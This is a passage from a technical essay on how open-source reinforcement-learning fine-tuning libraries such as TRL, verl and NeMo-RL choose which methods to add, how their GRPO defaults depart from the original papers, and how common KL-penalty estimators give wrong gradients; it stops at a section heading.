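Demand is also hard to measure. TRL's maintainers look at how many people have requested a method or reacted to a request, and in one thread they considered whether other libraries had implemented it. But the most requested method in Pan's data received only eight requests across all seven libraries in 21 months. TRL's usage statistics don't measure demand for new methods, because they only cover trainers that TRL already has. A maintainer who waits for requests will see very little demand for almost any new method, whether or not it is useful.

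The maintainers of verl are far more open to outsiders. In their contribution guide, they invite "contributions of any kind" and ask for tests and updated documentation, but they don't specify how much evidence a new method needs. Many methods arrive as recipes, which are example programs that sit outside the main training code. ByteDance's DAPO, the source of clip-higher, is one of them, and the maintainers use the project page to direct readers to the recipe if they want to reproduce its results. A recipe is easy to accept because it can't break anyone else's training. The maintainers hadn't declined any of the 20 other proposals in the table, but they had left 12 open, and 7 had lapsed in scheduled cleanups.

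Slime is different again because Z.ai uses it to train its own models. *Contributing to slime* puts the company's internal needs first. The developers welcome bug fixes and general speed improvements that they can verify with automated tests or in their normal training runs. They don't want large rewrites, which would make it harder to keep the public and internal versions in step, and they ask people who want to publish a complete implementation of an algorithm to use a separate repository. These frank rules let outsiders see quickly whether a contribution would fit, but they also mean that Z.ai's training plans largely determine what other users get.

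NeMo-RL's reviewers put more weight on evidence. They asked for training results in 8 of the 13 merged pull requests that added recent methods, and one NVIDIA developer withdrew a correction to the KL penalty after experiments showed no gain. These checks may be one reason NeMo-RL takes longer to add methods, with a median delay from publication to inclusion of 167 days, compared with 35 for TRL and 25 for verl.

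All of these look permissive compared with scikit-learn, the standard Python library for older kinds of machine learning. According to scikit-learn's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the maintainers normally consider an algorithm only if it is at least three years old, has 200 citations and is widely used. They make exceptions for clear improvements to a method that is already popular. They explain that every addition needs attention for years, often after its original author has lost interest, and that volunteers do much of the work in their free time. They also rarely release anything as experimental, so new code goes straight into heavy use.

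The maintainers of scikit-learn lowered the citation requirement from 1,000 in version 0.15 to 200 in version 0.16. But in 2023 Gaël Varoquaux, one of the project's leading developers, wrote that the bar in practice had become even higher than the written one, because the team now gave priority to things like documentation.

Under scikit-learn's rule, GRPO would not qualify until February 2027, three years after its publication, although all seven reinforcement learning libraries already include it. GSPO would not qualify until July 2028. Researchers may well have moved on to other methods by then, so a fine-tuning library could hardly use this rule. But the wait gives other people time to test whether a method works. When maintainers add a method within a week, they rely mostly on the original paper and its authors' reputation.

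### Pull requests written by AI

AI coding agents have made it much easier to turn a paper into a pull request, but somebody still has to review the result. In the June 2026 version of Hugging Face's *Contribute to Transformers*, the maintainers of Transformers, which TRL builds on, wrote that agent-written pull requests and comments were overwhelming them. They asked new users not to submit work that came entirely from an agent, but still allowed agents to help with drafting. By July, Hugging Face was asking first-time contributors not to use agents for pull requests at all. The maintainers argue that a person who only passes on an agent's output adds nothing, since the reviewers could have run the agent themselves.

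Most projects with a policy are less restrictive. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) found 118 policies among 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 78% allow contributions made with AI, 22% discourage them, and 74% require a human to take part. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) surveyed the 2,000 most popular repositories and 36 other projects and organizations, and found 281 policies, of which 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use. The most common defenses against low-quality AI submissions are closing pull requests aggressively, banning users and disallowing fully autonomous agents.

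llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, has one of the stricter policies. Its *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for AI agents working on the project, prohibits all AI-generated pull requests. Projects also borrow instructions from each other. For example, verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions* is adapted from verl's guide, which verl's developers had adapted from vLLM's.

AI help with writing code probably removes only a minor obstacle to adding new training methods. Pull requests that added recent methods changed a median of only 117 lines in the library's own code, and many proposals were already waiting for a reply. More submissions will make that queue longer. Maintainers who can't keep up may rely even more on people they know, and rules that single out first-time contributors also favor those people.

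### Does leaving methods out do harm?

If most new methods are no better than the old ones, users lose little when maintainers ignore them. Some evidence that new methods are no better comes from DPO, which has inspired dozens of variants. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights using plain DPO and 19 variants, running each five times. All runs used the same data, optimizer and surrounding code, so only the method varied. Li tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

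None of the variants was significantly better than plain DPO. With 19 comparisons, at least one could easily look significant by luck at the usual 5% level. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons:

$$\frac{0.05}{19} \approx 0.0026$$

Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. The best variant, ORPO, reached 53.9%, but the difference was not significant because its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold. The only variant that differed significantly from DPO was SimPO, which scored lower, at 38.2%. Li compares this with a 2018 study of GANs, a type of image generator, in which most proposed improvements also failed to beat the original method under equal conditions.

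This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the variants are useless. Scores varied so much between runs that a variant would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the test, and many useful improvements are smaller than that. Li also used each method's published settings without tuning them. In addition, Li's program didn't set a random seed for the PyTorch tool that shuffles the training data, so the tool used the same default seed every time. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical in all five runs, so these weren't independent repetitions. Li later fixed the bug and repeated the main comparisons, including plain DPO and SimPO, but not the full set of 20. The results also don't necessarily apply to the methods that Pan counted, because that count left out the DPO family.

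Reports of training failures give some support to the maintainers' choices. Pan searched 7,075 issues and discussions and found 48 such reports. The most common named cause, in 12 reports, was a mismatch between the probabilities that the rollout engine and the trainer compute. The libraries include eight methods for dealing with this mismatch. By contrast, 218 of the general methods deal with sparse rewards, where the policy hardly ever earns any reward, and that problem appeared in none of the reports. Users may have the problem without reporting it, but the libraries do at least address one that users often report. Developers of very large models also seem to find some of the libraries' methods useful. Their technical reports mention using 8 of the 13 recent methods that at least three libraries include, although it isn't clear who influenced whom.

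The methods these libraries include may be quite different from the ones people use. An included method can go unused for years, and people may favor one that is available only in a researcher's own repository. Users can also often add a new reward or a new way of picking prompts without changing the library.

The more likely harm is to people who train small models. The included methods come disproportionately from papers that used large models, and a method's ranking can change with model size. SimPO was the worst of the five offline methods that Li compared at 1.5 billion weights and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% to plain DPO's 83.9%. Li also trained a model with half a billion weights, which scored 19.6% before training, 19.9% after GSPO and 32.5% after a standard version of GRPO. That is a single untuned comparison on one test, and GSPO was developed to stabilize much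 larger models. But a user who sees GSPO in all seven libraries could easily conclude that it is an improvement at any size.

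## How default settings become the method people use

A library's default settings determine which version of a method most of its users run, and that version may differ from the one in the original paper. For example, someone who gives TRL's GRPO trainer only a model, some prompts and a scoring function will train without the KL penalty used in *DeepSeekMath* and with a different rule for averaging the loss. Hugging Face introduces the trainer as the method from that paper and explains both differences further down the documentation page.

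### What changed in 2025

TRL's GRPO trainer used to apply the KL penalty by default. A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* gives its default strength as 0.04, the same value as in DeepSeekMath. The default rule for averaging the loss changed in stages. An earlier default, `bnpo`, already averaged over tokens, but separately on each GPU. The current default, `dapo`, averages over all the tokens in a training step.

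Hugging Face doesn't date these changes in its documentation, but the current defaults almost certainly arrived between March and September 2025. The papers the maintainers cite as their reasons came out in March, and version 0.22.1, which Hugging Face had released by 1 September, has both defaults. Anyone who upgraded during those months without setting the two values in their own script started training towards a different objective.

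People who want the original method now have to change the default settings. In its *Paper Index*, Hugging Face tells them to set `loss_type` to "grpo" and `beta`, the penalty strength, to 0.001. DeepSeekMath reports some of its hyperparameters, including a penalty strength of 0.04 and 64 answers per question, so the recommended settings don't quite match the original ones. Hugging Face took the 0.001 from DeepSeek-R1 because, according to a comment in the example, the DeepSeekMath paper doesn't specify its hyperparameters.

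### Three ways to average the loss

GRPO produces a loss for every token of every answer, but the optimizer needs one number per training step. Loss aggregation is the rule for combining them. Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss of token $t$ in answer $i$, $n_i$ the length of that answer in tokens, and $G$ the number of answers. Then the three main rules, each a sum over every token of every answer, are

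$$\text{per answer:}\quad \sum_{i,t}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,n_i}$$

$$\text{per token:}\quad \sum_{i,t}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{n_1+\dots+n_G}$$

$$\text{constant:}\quad \sum_{i,t}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,L}$$

The per-answer rule comes from DeepSeekMath, the per-token rule from DAPO, and the constant rule from Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). TRL sets the constant $L$ to the maximum answer length.

Suppose the policy writes two answers to a question. The right one has 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, and the wrong one has 900 tokens and an advantage of −1. With $L$ set to 1,000, the rules give these weights:

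| Rule | Weight of each token in the right answer | Weight of each token in the wrong answer | Wrong answer's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer | 1/200 | 1/1,800 | 50% |
| Per token | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 90% |
| Constant | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 90% |

Under the per-answer rule, both answers count equally as a whole, so each token of the long wrong answer gets only a ninth of the weight of a token in the short right one. If the wrong answer had been 100 tokens long, the penalty on each of its tokens would have been nine times as large. The rule therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. It also reinforces short right answers more per token than long ones.

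There is also a mathematical reason to weight all tokens equally. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. If $J$ is the expected reward and $A(y)$ the advantage of answer $y$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[A(y)\sum_{t}\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

This expression does not divide by the length of the answer. The constant rule keeps the expression's proportions exactly, because dividing everything by the same number changes only the overall scale.

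The per-token rule comes close to removing length bias, but some remains between training steps. If the next step has two answers of 100 tokens each, each token has a weight of 1/200, five times as much as in the previous step, only because the answers are shorter. Under the constant rule, the weight stays at 1/2,000. TRL's version of the per-token rule reduces the problem by counting tokens across all the prompts in a step, since totals over many answers vary less. Hugging Face's documentation describes DAPO's rule inconsistently, as eliminating length bias in the list of settings but as only reducing it in the longer explanation.

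The maintainers don't say why they didn't make the constant rule the default. One practical drawback is that $L$ depends on another setting, the maximum length. Raising that length from 256 tokens to 4,096 would make every gradient 16 times smaller. AdamW mostly cancels such a change because it scales each step by the size of earlier gradients, but other parts of training, such as the limit on gradient size, would behave differently.

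The bias is older than GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by the length of the answer, but Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, found the division in every popular open-source PPO implementation they examined, including those in TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, in which all sequences have the same length and averaging over them does no harm. If they are right, a coding habit became part of the standard method before anyone had argued for it. (Averaging has also caused a serious bug in supervised fine-tuning.)

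It is less clear how much the choice of rule matters in practice. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), a proposal for better record-keeping in research on AI agents, credits Dr. GRPO's averaging rule with gains of 7.3 and 15.7 percentage points over two other models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and says that data, model and algorithm were unchanged. That claim is too strong, because other groups had trained the two comparison models with their own recipes, and Dr. GRPO also changes how the advantage is computed. AIME has only 30 questions, so a gain of 7.3 points is about two more correct answers.

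Zichen Liu and colleagues also compared their version of the rule directly with the original on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The two reached similar rewards, but wrong answers grew much longer under the original. On this evidence, the main benefit of changing the rule is shorter wrong answers, which saves computation, and any gain in accuracy is uncertain.

### Why the penalty went

Hugging Face gives two reasons for setting `beta` to zero. The first is that several studies, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and the Dr. GRPO paper, found the penalty inessential for GRPO, so leaving it out had become common practice. The second is that training without the penalty doesn't need a reference model, which saves GPU memory and the time to run that model. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the memory saved is about 14 gigabytes. This saving became possible on 18 February 2025,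 when TRL's maintainers merged *GRPO*, a pull request by ingambe (2025) that stops the library from loading the reference model when `beta` is zero.

All three studies were about reasoning, and their arguments depend on that. Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed out that a program which checks the final answer doesn't overrate answers the way a reward model can, so the penalty isn't needed. The DAPO paper argued instead that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, and that a penalty on moving would hold it back.

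TRL's GRPO trainer applies no KL penalty by default, whether the reward comes from an answer checker or a learned reward model, although people invented the penalty for learned reward models. The first GRPO example in the documentation for version 0.22.1 rewarded answers for containing many different characters. It was only a demonstration, but without the penalty, nothing in the objective would keep such a model writing sensible text. The penalty can also help preserve safety training from an earlier stage.

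Users also lose a way of noticing the drift, because TRL's GRPO trainer reports the KL divergence during training only if `beta` is above zero. The loss is a poor substitute. The forum thread began with a user whose reported loss was almost exactly zero, although the size of the gradients showed that the model was learning. Another user multiplied the run's final KL divergence, about 0.00055, by the default penalty strength of 0.04 and got 0.000022, very close to the reported loss. The advantages, which are relative to the group, had cancelled out, leaving only the penalty.

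### A default that matches none of the papers

TRL's users are running only one part of DAPO, despite the name `dapo`. The table compares TRL's defaults with the three methods they draw on.

| | DeepSeekMath | DAPO | Dr. GRPO | TRL's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | yes | no | no | no |
| Loss averaging | per answer | per token | constant | per token |
| Divides the advantage by the standard deviation | yes | yes | no | yes |
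| Allows larger increases than decreases in probability | no | yes | no | no |
| Replaces prompts whose answers all earn the same reward | no | yes | no | no |

TRL's default includes DAPO's per-token averaging, the change that raised scores least in the paper's tests. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added their changes one at a time to a model with 32 billion weights and measured its score on AIME 2024. Standard GRPO reached 30%. Leaving out answers that hit the length limit raised the score to 36%, a higher upper clipping limit to 38%, and a gradual penalty for excessive length to 41%. Per-token averaging brought it to 42%, and replacing prompts that give no signal brought it to 50%. The gains might have been different in another order. Yu and colleagues kept per-token averaging mainly because it made training more stable and led to healthier growth in answer length.

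TRL offers some of DAPO's other changes as options. Users can raise the upper clipping limit to the 0.28 that DAPO recommends, but the default is 0.2, the same as the lower limit. They can also exclude answers that hit the length limit. Hugging Face repeats DAPO's advice that this is good practice for stable training, but leaves the option off by default.

This matters more because another default limits answers to 256 tokens. Hugging Face's current example script trains a small model on DeepMath-103K, a large collection of mathematics problems, using the default settings. If the model needs 300 tokens to solve a problem, it gets cut off before its final answer and receives no reward, and the trainer then lowers the probability of the reasoning written so far. Most people who train reasoning models probably notice the cut-off answers and raise the limit, but the effect of the averaging rule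 isn't visible in the output.

Dividing by the standard deviation is the only contested part of the original that TRL has kept. Zichen Liu and colleagues object that it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, because nearly all answers to those questions earn the same reward, which makes the standard deviation small. It also magnifies grading mistakes. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026), a study of training in noisy environments, gives the example of a group of eight correct answers, one of which the grader wrongly marks as a failure. The mismarked answer gets an advantage of −2.47, and the others get +0.35 each. Without the division, the mismarked answer would get −0.875, so the default nearly triples the penalty for a correct answer.

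### Papers that inherit the defaults

Sakib's experiments show how defaults get into research. Sakib used TRL's GRPO trainer to train a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion weights to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. The experiments tested whether it helps to expose all the answers in a group to the same random faults, such as a tool that stops responding. Sakib lists per-token averaging as "the trainer default" and notes that there was no KL term. Both settings applied to every run, although Sakib was not studying them.

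The trainer's default settings complicated the link between the paper's mathematics and its experiments. Sakib proves that sharing the faults leaves the gradient unbiased if the advantage is an answer's reward minus the average of the others. The proof doesn't extend to advantages divided by the standard deviation, which the trainer uses. Sakib therefore measured the gradient's variance for two kinds of noise at eight points in training. Sharing the faults lowered the variance in all 16 cases with the simple advantage, and in 15 with a version closer to the one used in training.

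Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a type of counting problem with a single integer answer. The study compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that generates many answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. On a selected set of training problems, GRPO led by 77.8% to 66.9%. Chaudhry used TRL 1.13.0 with a KL coefficient of zero and the `dapo` loss. It isn't clear from the paper whether Chaudhry chose these settings or left them unchanged, but either way the method reported as "GRPO" is TRL's mixture.

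Per-token averaging did not keep the answers short. Chaudhry cut off answers at 4,352 tokens. On a set of harder problems, the untrained model hit that limit 13% of the time and the GRPO models between 26% and 48%, depending on their training problems. Since cut-off answers counted as wrong, Chaudhry drew no conclusions from the harder set. Every GRPO run used the same averaging rule, so we can't tell from this experiment whether another would have helped. The models may also have written more because longer reasoning works better on this task.

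Both papers report the settings, so a careful reader can work out what ran. But two examples aren't enough to show how common this is, and many papers describe their training in less detail. Masters and colleagues call two papers that both "trained with GRPO" structurally non-comparable unless both name the variant. That seems right for comparisons between papers. Chaudhry's comparison within a single study is still informative because both methods had the same model, problems and answer checker, but it tests only one version of GRPO.

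### What "trained with GRPO" can mean

TRL alone now offers many versions of GRPO. Its GRPO trainer had four loss types in September 2025 and eight by June 2026. Users can also choose among three ways of scaling rewards, and whether to compare probabilities for each token or for the whole answer. With only the four older loss types, these settings allow 24 combinations, not counting the KL penalty.

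The TRL-based library ms-swift also has options called `bnpo` and `dapo`, and Swift's *Loss Types* defines them as TRL does. But `bnpo` averages within each GPU's batch, so the result depends on how the user divides the work. Hugging Face notes that with one answer per GPU at a time, it becomes the original per-answer rule. Two people could therefore use the same setting and total batch size but train with different rules because one has GPUs with less memory.

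Masters and colleagues report that TRL, verl and OpenRLHF differ in three defaults: whether the library drops groups in which every answer earns the same reward, how it averages the loss, and whether the two clipping limits are separate. They don't list the values, and their claim about averaging looks too strong, because verl's developers have taken essentially the same position as TRL. In 2025, they gave per-token averaging as the default in their GRPO guide and warned that per-answer averaging could be unstable for long reasoning.

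The libraries did differ on the KL penalty. It was also off by default in verl, but the developers told users to turn it on for GRPO, and their example scripts set its strength to 0.001. OpenRLHF's default that year was 0.01, and EasyDeL's is 0.04. These numbers aren't fully comparable, since libraries estimate the penalty in different ways.

In verl, the default algorithm is PPO and the default number of answers per prompt is one, so users have to change settings to run GRPO. Most presumably start from an example script and edit it, so the script's values become their effective defaults. Unlike TRL's defaults, these values appear in the user's own file, where someone might read them.

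Changing the averaging rule in verl can also greatly change the size of the gradient. Masters and colleagues compare two of its options, one that averages over all tokens and another that adds up the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. In the example with two answers, the first gives every token a weight of 1/1,000 and the second a weight of 1/2, 500 times as much. Tokens have the same weights relative to one another under both options, and AdamW would cancel most of the difference in gradient size. But developers usually cap the size of the gradient, and the same cap could apply at nearly every step under one option and hardly ever under the other.

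Libraries also differ in how they handle a crash in the scoring program. Masters and colleagues found that Verifiers, a library for building training tasks, gives the answer a reward of zero, while TRL marks a missing score as not a number. Zero is also the reward for a wrong answer. If the other seven answers in the group are correct, the eighth gets the same large negative advantage as in Sakib's example, and the policy learns to avoid that answer because of a software fault.

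### How much an implementation can matter

Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning have studied this problem for years, mostly with simulated robots and video games. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* that different implementations of the same algorithm could give very different results. They also split ten runs that differed only in their random seeds into two groups of five, and the groups' averages looked like results from two different algorithms. Any comparison of implementations therefore needs enough runs to rule out luck.

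Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, studied why PPO outperformed its predecessor, TRPO. They identified nine details in PPO's code that were not part of its central idea, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They then trained both algorithms with and without these details and found that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage. Two years later, Huang, Dossa and colleagues listed 37 details in *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*.

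The largest recent test is *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). It trained the PPO implementations from five popular libraries five times on each of 56 Atari games, with the same hyperparameters throughout, using about 10,000 GPU hours in total. Each run was scored on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional human tester, and scores above 1 counted as superhuman. Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's original Baselines were superhuman in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou were superhuman in less than 15%.

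Hundal and colleagues suspect serious bugs in the two weaker implementations but didn't track them down. They concentrated on the three strong ones, which performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in nine games. At the 5% level they used, about three of 56 games would differ by chance, so a few of the nine differences may be flukes, but others are far too large to be. In Atlantis, for example, Baselines averaged 2.1 million points and the other two about 0.9 million.

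A default in another package caused the gap in Atlantis. Baselines ran its games through Gym, which by default let an episode continue past 108,000 frames. The other two libraries used Gym's successor, Gymnasium, which stopped episodes at 108,000. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit for Baselines, its average fell to 0.85 million, and the significant differences disappeared in Atlantis and two other games. They also found that the libraries limited and averaged gradients differently, which looked more important but explained none of the gaps. The differences in the other six games remain unexplained.

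Hundal and colleagues next checked whether a change of implementation could overturn a published finding. They used the DDPG code from Stable Baselines3 to repeat three experiments from a 2017 paper on reproducibility by Islam and colleagues. That paper had recommended settings for the DDPG algorithm on a simulated running robot. The recommended batch size was still the best, but the recommended network now tied with a smaller one, and leaving the rewards unscaled tied with scaling them. Someone using the newer library would therefore have had no reason to prefer two of the three recommended settings. Hundal and colleagues also found 23 papers, from 2017 to 2024, that treated implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable.

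These numbers don't apply directly to language models. An Atari agent starts untrained and can fail to learn at all, whereas post-training starts with a model that already writes fluently, so a poor implementation is more likely to lower the score by a few points than to ruin the result.

The details do matter for language models, however. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce OpenAI's early work on training models to summarize Reddit posts, and documented more than 20 details they considered important. For example, a reward model's score for an unfinished summary means little, so they replaced it with a fixed score of −1, which also taught the model to finish its summaries. Huang is also an author of TRL, whose PPO trainer has a setting that penalizes unfinished answers in this way but is off by default.

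## Approximations in the code that change the training objective

A library can change the training objective when its code approximates a quantity that would take too much compute to calculate. This is harder to notice than a default setting, which anyone can look up. Two such approximations are common in reinforcement learning libraries. One is an estimate of the KL penalty that has the wrong gradient. The other is the use of a separate rollout engine, whose probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's.

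### Three estimates of the KL divergence

The exact KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is an average over every possible answer, and there are far too many to add up. Libraries therefore estimate it from the answers that the policy has already written, using the ratio of the two models' probabilities, $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, described three estimators in a blog post, and programmers now call them k1, k2 and k3:

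$$k_1 = -\log w \qquad\qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2 \qquad\qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

The first estimator, k1, applies the definition of the divergence to one sample. It is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative although the true divergence never is. The third, k3, adds $w - 1$ to k1. This term averages exactly zero over the policy's own answers, so k3 is also right on average. It usually cancels much of the noise, and it keeps k3 from being negative. The second, k2, is slightly wrong on average but has little noise when the two models are close.

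k3 is usually the best choice for measuring the divergence. DeepSeekMath also used it for training, by adding it to the loss, and many later projects copied this. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that adding k3 to the loss doesn't produce the intended penalty, because differentiating a good estimate of the divergence doesn't always give a good estimate of its gradient. The paper lists TRL and Open Instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's post-training code, among the affected projects.

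### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

A case with two possible answers, A and B, shows the problem. The policy gives each a probability of 50%, while the reference model gives A 90% and B 10%. The policy has a single adjustable number, the logit $\theta$, and gives A the probability $\sigma(\theta)$, so $\theta$ starts at 0. The true divergence is 0.511 and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is −0.549. The optimizer moves against the gradient, so the penalty should raise $\theta$ and bring the policy closer to the reference model.

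| | Value if the sample is A | Value if it is B | Average value | Gradient if the sample is A | Gradient if it is B | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 | −0.294 | −0.805 | −0.549 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 | −0.400 | −0.400 | −0.400 |
| Exact | | | 0.511 | | | −0.549 |

k1 and k3 estimate the KL divergence correctly, but their gradients are wrong. Using k1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient but no penalty on average. Only k2 has the correct gradient, although it overestimates the divergence by almost half.

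The reason is that a change in the weights affects the divergence in two ways. It changes the estimate for each answer, and it changes how often the policy writes that answer. For an estimator $\hat{k}$ that is right on average, the full gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \hat{k}(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat{k}(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

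When a library puts the estimate in the loss, PyTorch treats the sampled answers as fixed data and computes only the first term of the gradient. A library that instead subtracts the estimate from the reward, as early systems for training on human preferences did, gets only the second term. For k1 the first term is zero, so subtracting it from the reward gives the full gradient. For k3 the two terms are −0.400 and −0.149, so neither method gives the full −0.549. The gradient of k2 is identical to the second term for k1, which is why k2 works in the loss.

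With k3 in the loss, the policy still moves towards the reference model, but it follows the gradient of a different quantity, the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The intended penalty averages over the policy's answers, and most papers call it the reverse KL. Averaging over the reference model's answers instead gives the forward KL. (Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the latter.) In the two-answer case, the gradient of the forward KL is just the policy's probability of A minus the reference model's, which is easy to compare with the intended gradient:

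| Policy's probability of A | Reference model's probability of A | Intended gradient | k3 in the loss | k3 in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | −0.020 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 90% | −0.549 | −0.400 | −0.149 |
| 1% | 50% | −0.045 | −0.490 | +0.445 |

When the two models are close, k3 in the loss gives almost exactly the right gradient. When the policy has nearly stopped giving an answer that the reference model often gives, k3 pulls it back toward the reference model about ten times too strongly on average. The pull also varies widely between samples. In the last row, 99 samples out of 100 have a gradient of about −0.005 and the other has a gradient of −48.5. In the reward, k3 applies almost no penalty while the models are close, and in the last row it has the wrong sign and pushes the policy further from the reference model.

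The two directions also lead to different final policies. Suppose that the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath. The best policy under the intended objective gives a wrong answer about once in eight billion attempts. Under the forward KL, Tang and Munos give the best policy as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

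where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy is still wrong 3.6% of the time. Real training runs stop long before they reach either optimum, but the same value of $\beta$ clearly means something different in the two cases.

Tang and Munos describe a second error. Libraries usually add up a separate estimate for each token, but each token also affects which tokens come later and how far they diverge from the reference model. A token-by-token loss leaves this effect out, even if the gradient for each token is correct.

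### How much the choice of estimator matters in practice

Tang and Munos first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared how much reward it gained for a given amount of drift from the reference model. It gained the least with k1 in the loss. With k3 in the loss, it did about as well as with the correct gradient, probably because it stayed so close to the reference model that the direction hardly mattered.

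In their other experiment, the two models started far apart. They trained the 8-billion-weight model to imitate one with 70 billion weights, using the KL divergence itself as the objective. The correct token-by-token gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 reduced it only a little. Including the effect on later tokens worked better still.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four penalty strengths between 0.05 and 1.

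| | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | No penalty on average; unstable in several runs, including three of the four with Llama | Correct gradient; stable |
| k3 | Forward KL for each token; stable | Wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse at every strength |

Training was stable with both k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward, but k1 in the reward led to higher scores on every test. With Qwen at a strength of 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. With Llama, it was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the sciences.

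These gains may not come entirely from correcting the direction. Putting k1 in the reward also accounts for each token's effect on later ones, which changes how strong the penalty is at a given $\beta$. Since both methods scored higher with weaker penalties, some of the gap could come from a difference in penalty strength. But Shah and colleagues measured how far the models had drifted and how varied their answers were, and concluded that neither explained the gap.

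Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about direction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine and tested it on seven question sets. They computed the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and sampled only from the rest. Training with the forward KL gave an average score of 42.3%, compared with 36.4% for the reverse KL. Adding a term that keeps the policy's choices more varied raised the reverse KL's score to 42.5%. k3 also follows the forward KL but reached only 34.8% under otherwise similar conditions, so the noise from estimating the divergence at each position from a single token may do more harm than the choice of direction.

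They also argue against counting a token's effect on later tokens when answers are long. In their tests, WARP, a method that counts this effect, averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. WARP differs from GRPO in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it makes it hard to say that the mathematically complete gradient is always better.

The best estimator also depends on the type of model. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, trained diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, training collapsed with k1 and was stable with k2, while the model hardly learned with k3. Their method estimates the divergence for the whole answer at once, so the ratio in k3 can become very large. A library that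 reused its standard k3 code for such a model would run into this problem, though users training other types of model might never see it.

### How the correction reached the libraries

According to Pan, an NVIDIA developer tried the KL correction in NeMo-RL in June 2025, the month Tang and Munos published it, but withdrew it because it showed no gain. A year later, another fix to the same code made the corrected gradient standard for every NeMo-RL run with a KL penalty.

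In TRL, a correction from the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 now applies whenever the penalty is on. It multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it. If the weights haven't changed in between, the ratio is exactly 1, so multiplying by it seems pointless. But the ratio has a gradient of its own, and by the product rule this adds the missing second term:

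$$\nabla\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,k_3\right) = \nabla k_3 + k_3\,\nabla \log \pi \qquad \text{when } \pi = \pi_{\text{old}}$$

In the first example this gives −0.400 − 0.149 = −0.549, the correct value. Zhang and Ba analyze a closely related estimator and confirm that this step alone switches the gradient from the forward to the reverse KL. The step still works token by token, so it omits effects on later tokens.

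Someone who set `beta` to 0.04 in an old TRL script and has since upgraded may therefore be training with a different penalty, even though the script hasn't changed. In other libraries, the user may have to choose the correct version. For verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, another reinforcement learning library, Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward; verl requires two.

### Does a wrong gradient matter if the penalty is small?

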